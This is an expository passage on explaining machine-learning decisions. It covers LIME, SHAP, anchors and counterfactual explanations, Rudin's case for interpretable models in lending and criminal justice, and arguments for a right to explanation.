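The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced the classifier's answers, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged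 whether each student had identified the snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because no comparison group simply took a second look at the photographs and nobody judged a good classifier. An explanation that made people suspicious of everything would also have reduced trust here, but general suspicion wouldn't have led 25 people to the right cause. Before the explanations, the students who mentioned snow had all guessed at other patterns as well. Afterwards they were much more certain that snow was what mattered.

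The researchers' other example is more realistic because nobody had planted the fault. They trained a classifier to sort messages from a public collection of internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME's explanations showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

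To find out how much this mattered, they collected web pages about the two subjects and used them to compare the classifier with one trained on cleaned-up messages.

| Classifier | Correct on newsgroup messages | Correct on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people online who knew a little about religion but weren't machine learning experts, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Most picked the better one, and they did best when software selected a varied set of messages for them to look at.

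Other recruits tried to repair the original classifier by marking words that it shouldn't use. Ten people began, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked, which produced ten versions. Five new people then worked on each version, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Each line of repairs took about 11 minutes of human work, and average accuracy rose on the web pages, which the recruits had never seen. Unlike the questionnaires in many recommender studies, this experiment measured whether the explanations led to a better system.

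### Dividing the score fairly

LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb, and the table above shows that the choice of weighting affects the answer. Another group of methods starts with conditions that a good division of the score should meet, then looks for the division that meets them. The mathematics comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how to share a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the payoff is the difference between her score and the average score.

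*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the use of this idea for explaining single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed a way to estimate the shares by sampling. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) later showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same additive form. They called their own version SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

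The calculation adds the facts about a person one at a time and records how the expected score changes. Suppose the four combinations of job and payment record are equally common. With no information about the applicant, the expected score is the average of all four scores, 0.45. Adding the fact that she has a stable job changes it to the average for people with stable jobs, and adding her payment record changes it to her own score.

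| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Stable job | 0.60 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 |
| Stable job and missed payments | 0.30 |

The effect of each fact depends on which comes first. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the possible orders:

| Order | Change due to the job | Change due to the payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | +0.15 | −0.30 |
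| Payment record first | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Average | +0.10 | −0.25 |

The explanation is therefore that her job raised her score by 0.10 and her payment record lowered it by 0.25, which takes it from the starting value of 0.45 to exactly 0.30.

For any number of facts, the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n facts, and S is any group of them that leaves out fact i. v(S) is the expected score when only the facts in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that score from adding fact i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With two facts, there are two orders and each fraction is one half.

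This may look like one reasonable way of averaging among many. Its defenders have a stronger argument, which is that no other division meets all four of Shapley's conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference between the score and the average.
- Symmetry: two facts that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Dummy: a fact that never makes a difference gets nothing.
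- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two others, each fact's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The toy lender shows how the proof works. The difference between the applicant's score and the average has three parts. Knowing only about the job raises the expected score by 0.15, and knowing only about the missed payments lowers it by 0.20. Together these would put her 0.05 below average, but she is 0.15 below. The remaining −0.10 appears only when both facts are known.

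Under the dummy and efficiency conditions, the first part goes entirely to the job and the second entirely to the payment record. Under symmetry and efficiency, the job and the payment record split the third equally, −0.05 each. By additivity, the totals are 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for the job and −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25 for the payment record. The conditions allow no other result, and the same argument works for any number of facts, because every such problem breaks into parts of this kind.

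Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from three conditions of their own. Local accuracy means that the explanation adds up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets no share. Consistency means that a feature's share can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. They point out that LIME with its usual settings can break local accuracy or consistency. It broke local accuracy in the toy example, where the middle row of the table gave the applicant 0.325 although her real score was 0.3.

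The theorem is true, but it takes v as given. Somebody has to decide what "not knowing" a fact means and which average to start from, and those choices can change the shares (see below). In the toy example, job and payment record are unrelated, which hides the effect of one of these choices. Sarpong and Commey describe two standard ways to fill in a missing fact. The first draws it from the whole population, and the second draws it only from people who match the applicant on the known facts. When facts are correlated, the two methods generally give different Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

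The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of groups doubles with every added fact, so twenty facts give more than a million. One shortcut, KernelSHAP, works much like LIME. It queries the model on a sample of altered cases and fits a weighted sum, but it weights those cases differently, so that the result approaches the Shapley values. Another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the values exactly and quickly, but it works only for models made of trees.

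Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the division agrees with how people assign credit. In one task, three men won money based on the best score any of them got in a quiz. The first answered five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they won $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The answers of 52 people agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods, as did the answers of 30 people in a similar task about symptoms. This suggests that the shares match people's intuitions about fairness. But the participants already understood these tiny models, so the result doesn't show that a loan applicant would understand a complex one after reading its SHAP values.

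### Rules with a stated precision

An explanation given as a list of numbers does not show which other cases it covers. LIME may correctly show that "not" contributed to a positive rating for "This is not bad". A reader could then wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in a sentence that contains "not good".

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, responded with *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is an if-then rule that is almost enough by itself to determine the model's output, such as "If the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will call it positive." An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting the rule in which the model gives the same output. *Anchors* required a precision of at least 95%. An anchor's coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies.

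The toy lender refuses three of its four possible cases, so "refuse everybody" has a precision of 75%. Adding the condition "has a stable job" lowers that to 50%. "If the applicant has missed payments, refuse" is right every time and covers half the cases, so it is the refused applicant's anchor. In a real example from the paper, a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website predicted a bad loan for borrowers with a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

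In the researchers' user study, 26 students tried to predict what a model would do in new cases and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor explanation of a model that predicted people's incomes, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases, but were right every time. After one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After a second explanation, however, LIME users were slightly more accurate on the same model (90% against 87%). The students worked faster with anchors throughout, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

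Anchors can also contradict each other, since two rules with different outcomes may apply to the same person. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran Ribeiro and colleagues' setups on income, reoffending and lending data, and found conflicting anchors in all of them, though Ribeiro and colleagues had thought such conflicts unlikely. An anchor with 95% precision can also have exceptions, and a refused applicant could be one of them.

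### What would have changed the outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing a change in the facts that would have altered it, without reporting how much each fact counted. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant who earned £30,000 and tells her it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

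To find the smallest change that works, they solve

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is an altered version, and y′ is the score she wanted. The first term penalises an altered version that misses the desired score, and the second penalises distance from her actual data. λ sets the balance between them, and the procedure keeps raising it until the altered version's score is close enough to the target. Software that trains a model by adjusting it to fixed data can also run this search, which adjusts the data and holds the model fixed.

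Everything depends on what counts as a small change. For distance, the researchers suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it means that a £1,000 change in income counts as small if incomes vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

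The lender in the toy example approves only one combination, so finding the applicant's counterfactual explanation doesn't require an optimiser. Her explanation is the one already given, that with a clean record she would have scored 0.9.

The SHAP explanation attributed only −0.25 to the same payment record, although a clean record would have raised her score by 0.6. Both numbers are correct, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with an otherwise identical person who has a clean record. Someone who read the SHAP value as a forecast would wrongly expect a clean record to raise her score only to 0.55.

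Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Even this network had 941 adjustable weights. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average predicted grade. Their first attempts used a cruder measure of distance and produced nonsense values, such as an earlier grade average of 8.4 and a race of −0.3, when the data recorded race only as 0 (white) or 1 (black). They fixed this by allowing only the two recorded values for race and changing the distance measure.

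According to one explanation, a black student would have received an average prediction if he or she had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been recorded as white. An explanation like this can reveal that a decision depended on race. But the researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't clear the model of discrimination, because a smaller change to other inputs may have been enough to alter the prediction. They think large-scale statistics are a better way to look for bias.

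Their argument for keeping the box closed starts from three things a decision subject wants to do, which are to understand the decision, contest it and seek recourse. One sentence is enough for the toy applicant to start on each. She learns that her payment record was decisive, so she knows which entry to dispute if the record is wrong and what would have to change if it is right, though she may not be able to change it. She does not need to know how the model combines its inputs. A description of that would probably not help her, because large networks have millions of parameters and people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

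The lender also benefits, since it can give such explanations without revealing its formula. Wachter and colleagues hoped this would make companies less resistant to explaining their decisions. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in CK's case.

The phrase "without opening the black box" describes only what the applicant receives. The calculation still requires access to the model that an outsider may not have. The lender's software must be able to query the model many times, and the researchers' own search also used the network's internal gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input. The applicant has to trust that the lender ran the search properly.

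They recognise that a single counterfactual can also be unhelpful, since it might name something the person can't change even though another change would have worked. They therefore recommend giving several different ones.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call local post-hoc algorithms the most prominent way to get an explanation. The uses they cite include debugging models, detecting discrimination, advising people on recourse and applying the European Union's AI Act.

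Compliance is the newest of these. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires organisations that use such systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten popular methods from 1 to 5 on several properties to work out which could help. SHAP, calculated exactly, got 5 both for naming only features that mattered and for not missing any. LIME got 2 on both. LIME, anchors and a counterfactual tool called DiCE all got 1 for stability, so similar cases or repeated runs can produce different explanations.

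The scores are the researchers' own judgements from reading the literature. ChatGPT supplied the first drafts, and the researchers changed every one. They say a high score does not prove legal compliance. Nor does it show that companies are using the method for this purpose.

The people who build models can use these explanations more easily than almost anyone else. According to Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, data engineers can easily read a chart of feature importance. Clinicians and energy traders who receive the same chart want to know things it doesn't show, such as why one variable outweighs another or what would happen if they intervened, and they may misread the chart as answering those questions.

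The case is strongest for debugging, because engineers can both read the charts and test what they suggest. Günther and colleagues prove that such explanations can be uninformative when a model may be arbitrarily complex (a result discussed below), but they think this may not be a big problem for debugging or exploring data. An engineer can treat the explanation as a hunch, and if it is wrong, she loses an afternoon. If LIME highlights the snow, she can paste the husky onto grass and run the classifier again. If it highlights "Posting", she can delete the word, retrain, and measure the accuracy on fresh data.

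The refused applicant usually can't do any of that. She has one decision and one explanation, and the only way to test the explanation may be to change her circumstances and apply again.

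## The view that important decisions need models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions as important as credit, bail or medical treatment. The rule that produced the decision is then also its explanation, and anyone with the rule can check it.

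Her main argument is a dilemma. Suppose a lender explains an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simple model matched the opaque one for every possible applicant, the lender could discard the opaque one. If it doesn't, it is wrong about somebody. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually can't tell. LIME's weighted sum for the toy applicant, for instance, was wrong about her opposite.

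The dilemma applies to explanations that stand in for the model, but not to a single true statement about it. "With a clean record you would have been approved" is true of the toy applicant, but nobody could rebuild the lender's table from it. Rudin objects that explanations this thin leave out too much. She shows the patches an image classifier highlights for "Siberian husky" beside those it highlights for "transverse flute". The two sets look nearly the same, so knowing which parts of the image mattered doesn't explain why the classifier's answer was "Siberian husky".

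An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. In Rudin's datasets both are correlated with race, so a second model built to explain such a model could match its outputs fairly well using race alone. A defendant would then be told that he was rated high-risk because he is black, although the original model did not use race.

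A theorem by Günther and colleagues gives Rudin some support. Explanations such as SHAP values, which they found uninformative for arbitrarily complex models, become informative when the model has to be simple, for example a decision tree of limited depth. So explanations of single outputs are most reliable for models that are already fairly simple.

Her other arguments are more practical. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't include how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. They could see this at once in a published formula. COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their form.

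This view does not apply to film recommendations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed through work on low-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few mistakes do little harm. It argues that high-stakes decisions require different practices.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A points scorecard adds up a few whole numbers. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. It gives up to three points for previous arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over.

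| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with no previous arrests scores 1, which means a 50% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record scores −1, which means 11.9%. Doctors have made scorecards like this by hand for decades, but a program called RiskSLIM chose these points. It searches for the card that best fits the data, using only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizing each item on the card.

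A rule list is a series of if-then statements that people read from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one, which their program CORELS learned from Florida court data. It predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
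2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

An additive model gives each input its own curve or table of points and adds up the results:

score = f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

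A reader can look at the curve for income without considering the other inputs. The toy lender doesn't fit this form, because the value of a stable job depends on the payment record. To handle such cases, some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, like the 0.4JR in the lender's formula.

### How CORELS proves that its list is the best

People have written short rule lists since the expert systems of the 1970s. Learning a good one from data is harder, because most programs add one rule at a time and never find out whether a different start would have ended better. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

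R = (share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the predictions to earn its place.

The Florida data gave CORELS about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 25 billion ways to arrange five of them in a list, so checking every list would be very slow. CORELS relies on the fact that a later rule can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, so R is 0.345. If the first two rules of another list alone misclassify 34%, its R will be at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, whatever rules follow. This is worse than 0.345, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules without checking each one.

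A few more shortcuts make the search fast enough. For example, if several people have identical records but different outcomes, any model must get some of them wrong, so CORELS can count those errors in advance. With this shortcut, CORELS found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to rule out all the others, whereas the search without it was still unfinished after two hours.

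The resulting certificate of optimality applies only to rule lists built from those candidate conditions and scored with that penalty on the data used for learning.

To test the lists on new cases, Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. They learned a list from nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the rest, and did this ten times. The lists varied slightly and were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. That difference is much smaller than the variation between tests.

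Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Its tie with the rule lists therefore suggests that the extra questions and the secrecy did not make it more accurate. Random forests and other standard methods provide better evidence about complexity, since they were not significantly more accurate than the rule lists on the same data either.

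### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition for explainable models of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each applicant, and asked entrants to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO asked for explanations but did not require a model that people could read in full. According to Rudin, the organisers hadn't expected that anyone could build one.

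Her group built one anyway. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe an additive model that sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group has its own table of points. For one input, called the external risk estimate, the points are roughly these:

| External risk estimate | Effect on the points towards default |
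|---|---|
| Below 64 | adds 1.80 |
| From 64 to 70 | adds 1.02 |
| From 71 to 75 | adds 0.27 |
| From 76 to 80 | subtracts 0.33 |
| Above 80 | subtracts 1.09 |

The model turns each group's points into a probability of default, then combines the ten probabilities into a final one. The researchers also forced some relationships to run in a sensible direction. For example, a longer credit history could never raise a person's predicted risk.

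Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe a practical benefit of seeing the points. A credit agency may praise a customer for using little credit and also warn her that she has too few accounts. She can't tell from this whether opening another account would help, but she could work it out from the tables of points.

The group also compared its model with many others. They tried each opaque model twice, once with the original data and once with the yes/no thresholds they had prepared for their own model.

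| Model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, prepared data |
|---|---|---|
| The group's additive model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network with two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The additive model's lead over XGBoost is not statistically significant, so the two are best treated as tied. Preparing the data made more difference than choosing between most of these models. The entry won the FICO Recognition Award.

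### Why several models can be equally good

Rudin's explanation for these ties concerns the data more than the algorithms. She calls the set of models that come close to the best achievable accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If ε is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept, the set is

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

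An invented example shows how a simple model can be about as accurate as a more complex one. A lender looks back at 1,000 borrowers from a time when it approved everybody. Only 20 of them had a clean record but no stable job, and 11 of those 20 repaid. A model that approves these 20 makes nine mistakes, and one that refuses them makes 11. If the models agree about everybody else, their accuracy differs by two cases in 1,000, which could easily be luck. The lender can therefore use the rule "approve anyone with a clean record", rather than one that also requires a stable job, without a measurable loss of accuracy.

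Real datasets can have many such groups, and models can differ on each one with little loss of accuracy. The more near-ties there are, the larger the Rashomon set, and the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect readable models to exist, but not as proof.

It fits her two main examples well. Reoffending and default are hard to predict from the available facts, and the best models were right only about two-thirds of the time for reoffending and three-quarters for default. Where the data contain a strong, intricate pattern, as photographs do, simple models should be too inaccurate to belong to the set. If the Rashomon set is large, equally accurate models may also refuse different people, which could give a refused person grounds for appeal (see below).

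### Accuracy in newer comparisons

Rudin limits her claim to tables whose columns make sense to a person, such as income or number of late payments. Researchers have since compared readable and opaque models on hundreds of such tables.

The results for neural networks mostly support her view. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though their advantage had narrowed over time.

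Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, also perform well on such tables. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Boosted trees still performed strongly, but the best neural networks matched or beat them after careful tuning and when several versions were combined.

At least one additive model performs about as well as boosted trees. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 300 datasets. It ranked in the top third of about 30 models, with results comparable to those of the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM. On 40 datasets, they then removed a whole region of cases from the training data, so that the model had to predict for kinds of cases it had not been trained on. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM did. This matters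 to lenders because future applicants may differ from past ones.

Meanwhile, opaque models have improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, puts their usual accuracy advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, scored 0.854 on average across 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. Neither comparison includes a readable model, but one that only matches boosted trees would presumably do worse than these models.

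A lender that insists on a readable model may now give up a few percentage points of accuracy. A loss of three points would mean 30 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and some of those would deny loans to applicants who would have repaid. This harm weakens the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth.

Rudin replies that reading a model helps people improve the data, a benefit that benchmarks can't test because they hold the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. The large gains came from reading the models, noticing faults in the data and fixing them. However, post-hoc explanations can lead to the same kind of repair, as the newsgroup experiment with LIME showed.

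Some researchers try to make the new models partly readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and kept its accuracy on 55 datasets. An applicant refused a loan could see which earlier borrowers counted against her, but not why the network treated them as similar to her, because the earlier steps are as opaque as before.

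### Images and language

Rudin argues that each field needs its own idea of a readable model. She accepts that a scorecard would be useless for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her group's example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These comparisons determine the answer rather than explaining it afterwards. The group's networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, a viewer can't read the network's learned criteria for what counts as a resemblance.

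Language tasks are even harder to handle with readable models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about post-hoc methods but thinks her remedy no longer works, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes putting a readable model between the language model and the decision. In a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then work out whether the person qualifies. An applicant could dispute a particular link in the diagram.

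So far this is a design, illustrated with a scenario. Leonelli calls translating text into variables the least certain part of the design, and a mistake there would enter the readable model as if it were a fact.

### Readable in name only

Lipton objected in a 2016 paper that no model is readable just because of its type. A linear model with hundreds of terms, or one whose inputs mean nothing to the reader, may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

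The newer additive models are open to this objection. The one that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has 23 inputs and a term for each of their 253 pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces such models learn are often so jagged that nobody can meaningfully interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only one simple shape for each pair. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. Much of the accuracy in the benchmarks may therefore come from models that people can't read in practice.

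One input to the FICO entry, the external risk estimate, is itself a summary of other risk markers, so a customer can see that a low estimate counted 1.80 points against her but not why the estimate was low.

Rudin responds partly by insisting on short models. She also points out that the reasons for a long model's decisions can still be short. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears". The lender would need to show a refused applicant only one condition that she meets. That condition would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but if she also met three others, correcting that one alone would not get her the loan.

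### Secrecy and cost

A company can't charge much for a three-rule list that anybody could copy. Rudin regards this as the one obstacle that only policy can remove. The FICO entrants also admitted that a readable model might suit FICO's customers better than it would suit FICO, which could have good reason to keep its formula secret.

Rudin suggests that a funder could pay a lump sum for a model and publish it. She also suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well, while the weaker would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would have been. Given the recent benchmarks, the weaker rule may be more useful. A lender whose opaque model was three points more accurate than a readable one would escape the ban, but under the reporting rule it would have to disclose the difference,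 and a regulator could decide whether that justified the opacity.

Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, so that a person who raises her credit score has also become a better borrower. This reply is convincing for inputs such as paying bills on time, but weaker for inputs that only correlate with reliability, because people may be able to change those without becoming more reliable.

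Readable models also take more work to build. Somebody has to decide what "readable" means for the task, and finding the best short model is computationally much harder than fitting a flexible one. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical scorecard by hand before RiskSLIM helped. Rudin argues that the extra analyst time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model for bail decisions, but concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to build such models. Post-hoc tools are easier to adopt because a company can add them to the model it already owns.

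### Whether the rule is any good

People can read a rule and still have no reason to accept it. CORELS's first rule predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. A 19-year-old defendant could see in seconds exactly why the list marked him as a risk, but he still wouldn't know whether a court ought to hold his age and sex against him.

Angelino and colleagues describe their lists as purely predictive, say that the lists can't be used to make policy, and leave open whether the lists are fair. The lists' error rates differ between black and white defendants in much the same way as those of COMPAS (discussed below). The lists predict whether a person will face a new charge, which depends on where the police look as well as on what the person does.

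The same caution applies to credit and medicine. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another method for learning readable rules, warns that these rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that nobody should treat their cut-off points as causal without checking them against expert knowledge. Clancey had found a similar problem in MYCIN, where a doctor could read the rule about tetracycline and children but not the reason for it.

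A rule is easier to argue about when people can read it. FICO could require that certain risk factors never count in the wrong direction, and anyone can check this in the tables. The defendant's lawyer can object to the first rule and propose deleting it, and the court can measure how much accuracy would be lost. The court can't settle from the data whether that accuracy justifies keeping the rule, because the answer depends on what it owes a 19-year-old.

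## The view that people are owed an explanation as a right

People who hold this view start from what an institution owes the people it has power over, whatever kind of model it uses. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives the example of IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain, a question the city could not have answered by making the model more accurate.

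Vredenburgh's argument rests on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers three abilities. People need to know the rules early enough to plan around them. They need to be able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. They also need some say in the rules, since they usually know their own interests better than the institution does. Being able to plan depends partly on being able to hold decision-makers to account. The refused applicant from the earlier example might spend two years building a clean payment record, but that plan makes sense only if she can get the lender to correct a wrong entry.

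Rights impose burdens on other people, so not every interest is a right. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an interest grounds a right only if it is important, widespread and under threat. The proposed protection must also work better than the alternatives, and its burdens must be tolerable to everyone affected.

She thinks informed self-advocacy is important enough to justify the right only in institutions that have authority over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders and employers. The right therefore covers a court run entirely by clerks but not a film recommender. Her main example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who dies without learning what he is supposed to have done.

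### Why a list of factors isn't enough

Vredenburgh argues that people are owed two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having it, which a person needs in order to object. A causal explanation covers what people generally have to do to meet the rule, which a person needs in order to plan. A causal explanation is more about the world than the model. An applicant might learn from it what helps people keep up with their payments, whereas a counterfactual explanation would show her which input to change.

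A critic could reply that evidence of wrongdoing is enough, and easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the federal employment regulator that the tests were discriminatory. The complaint was made without an explanation, but Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and most people in Behm's position would not have known that a red score might be grounds for a complaint.

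The same problem arises when an employer rejects a job applicant because of her credit score. Even if she learns that the score was the reason, she may not know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She can challenge the employer's reasoning only if she knows what it was.

It is harder to give everyone a useful explanation at a reasonable cost. A short explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and writing a separate one for each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it.

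She supports the first half with an Australian scheme for detecting welfare overpayments. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the software would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work and were entitled to benefits, and would send them a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without seeing the details of their own calculation.

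For the second half, she turns to Indiana, which automated decisions about who could receive welfare. Claimants got notices saying "failure to cooperate". In the past they could have called a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. Mary Louis had the same difficulty with SafeRent.

The Australian example works because the general method was at fault. But in CK's case, what the credit-scoring firm told her contradicted the profile it had generated, and a correct description of the firm's general rules would not have revealed that. Vredenburgh does allow more personal explanations for decisions that matter a great deal, and she would rule out opaque procedures altogether where they impose serious harms or withhold entitlements and people can't learn how to comply. Elsewhere she accepts simplified models of complex ones, so Rudin's objection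 that a simplified model must be wrong about somebody also applies to her proposal.

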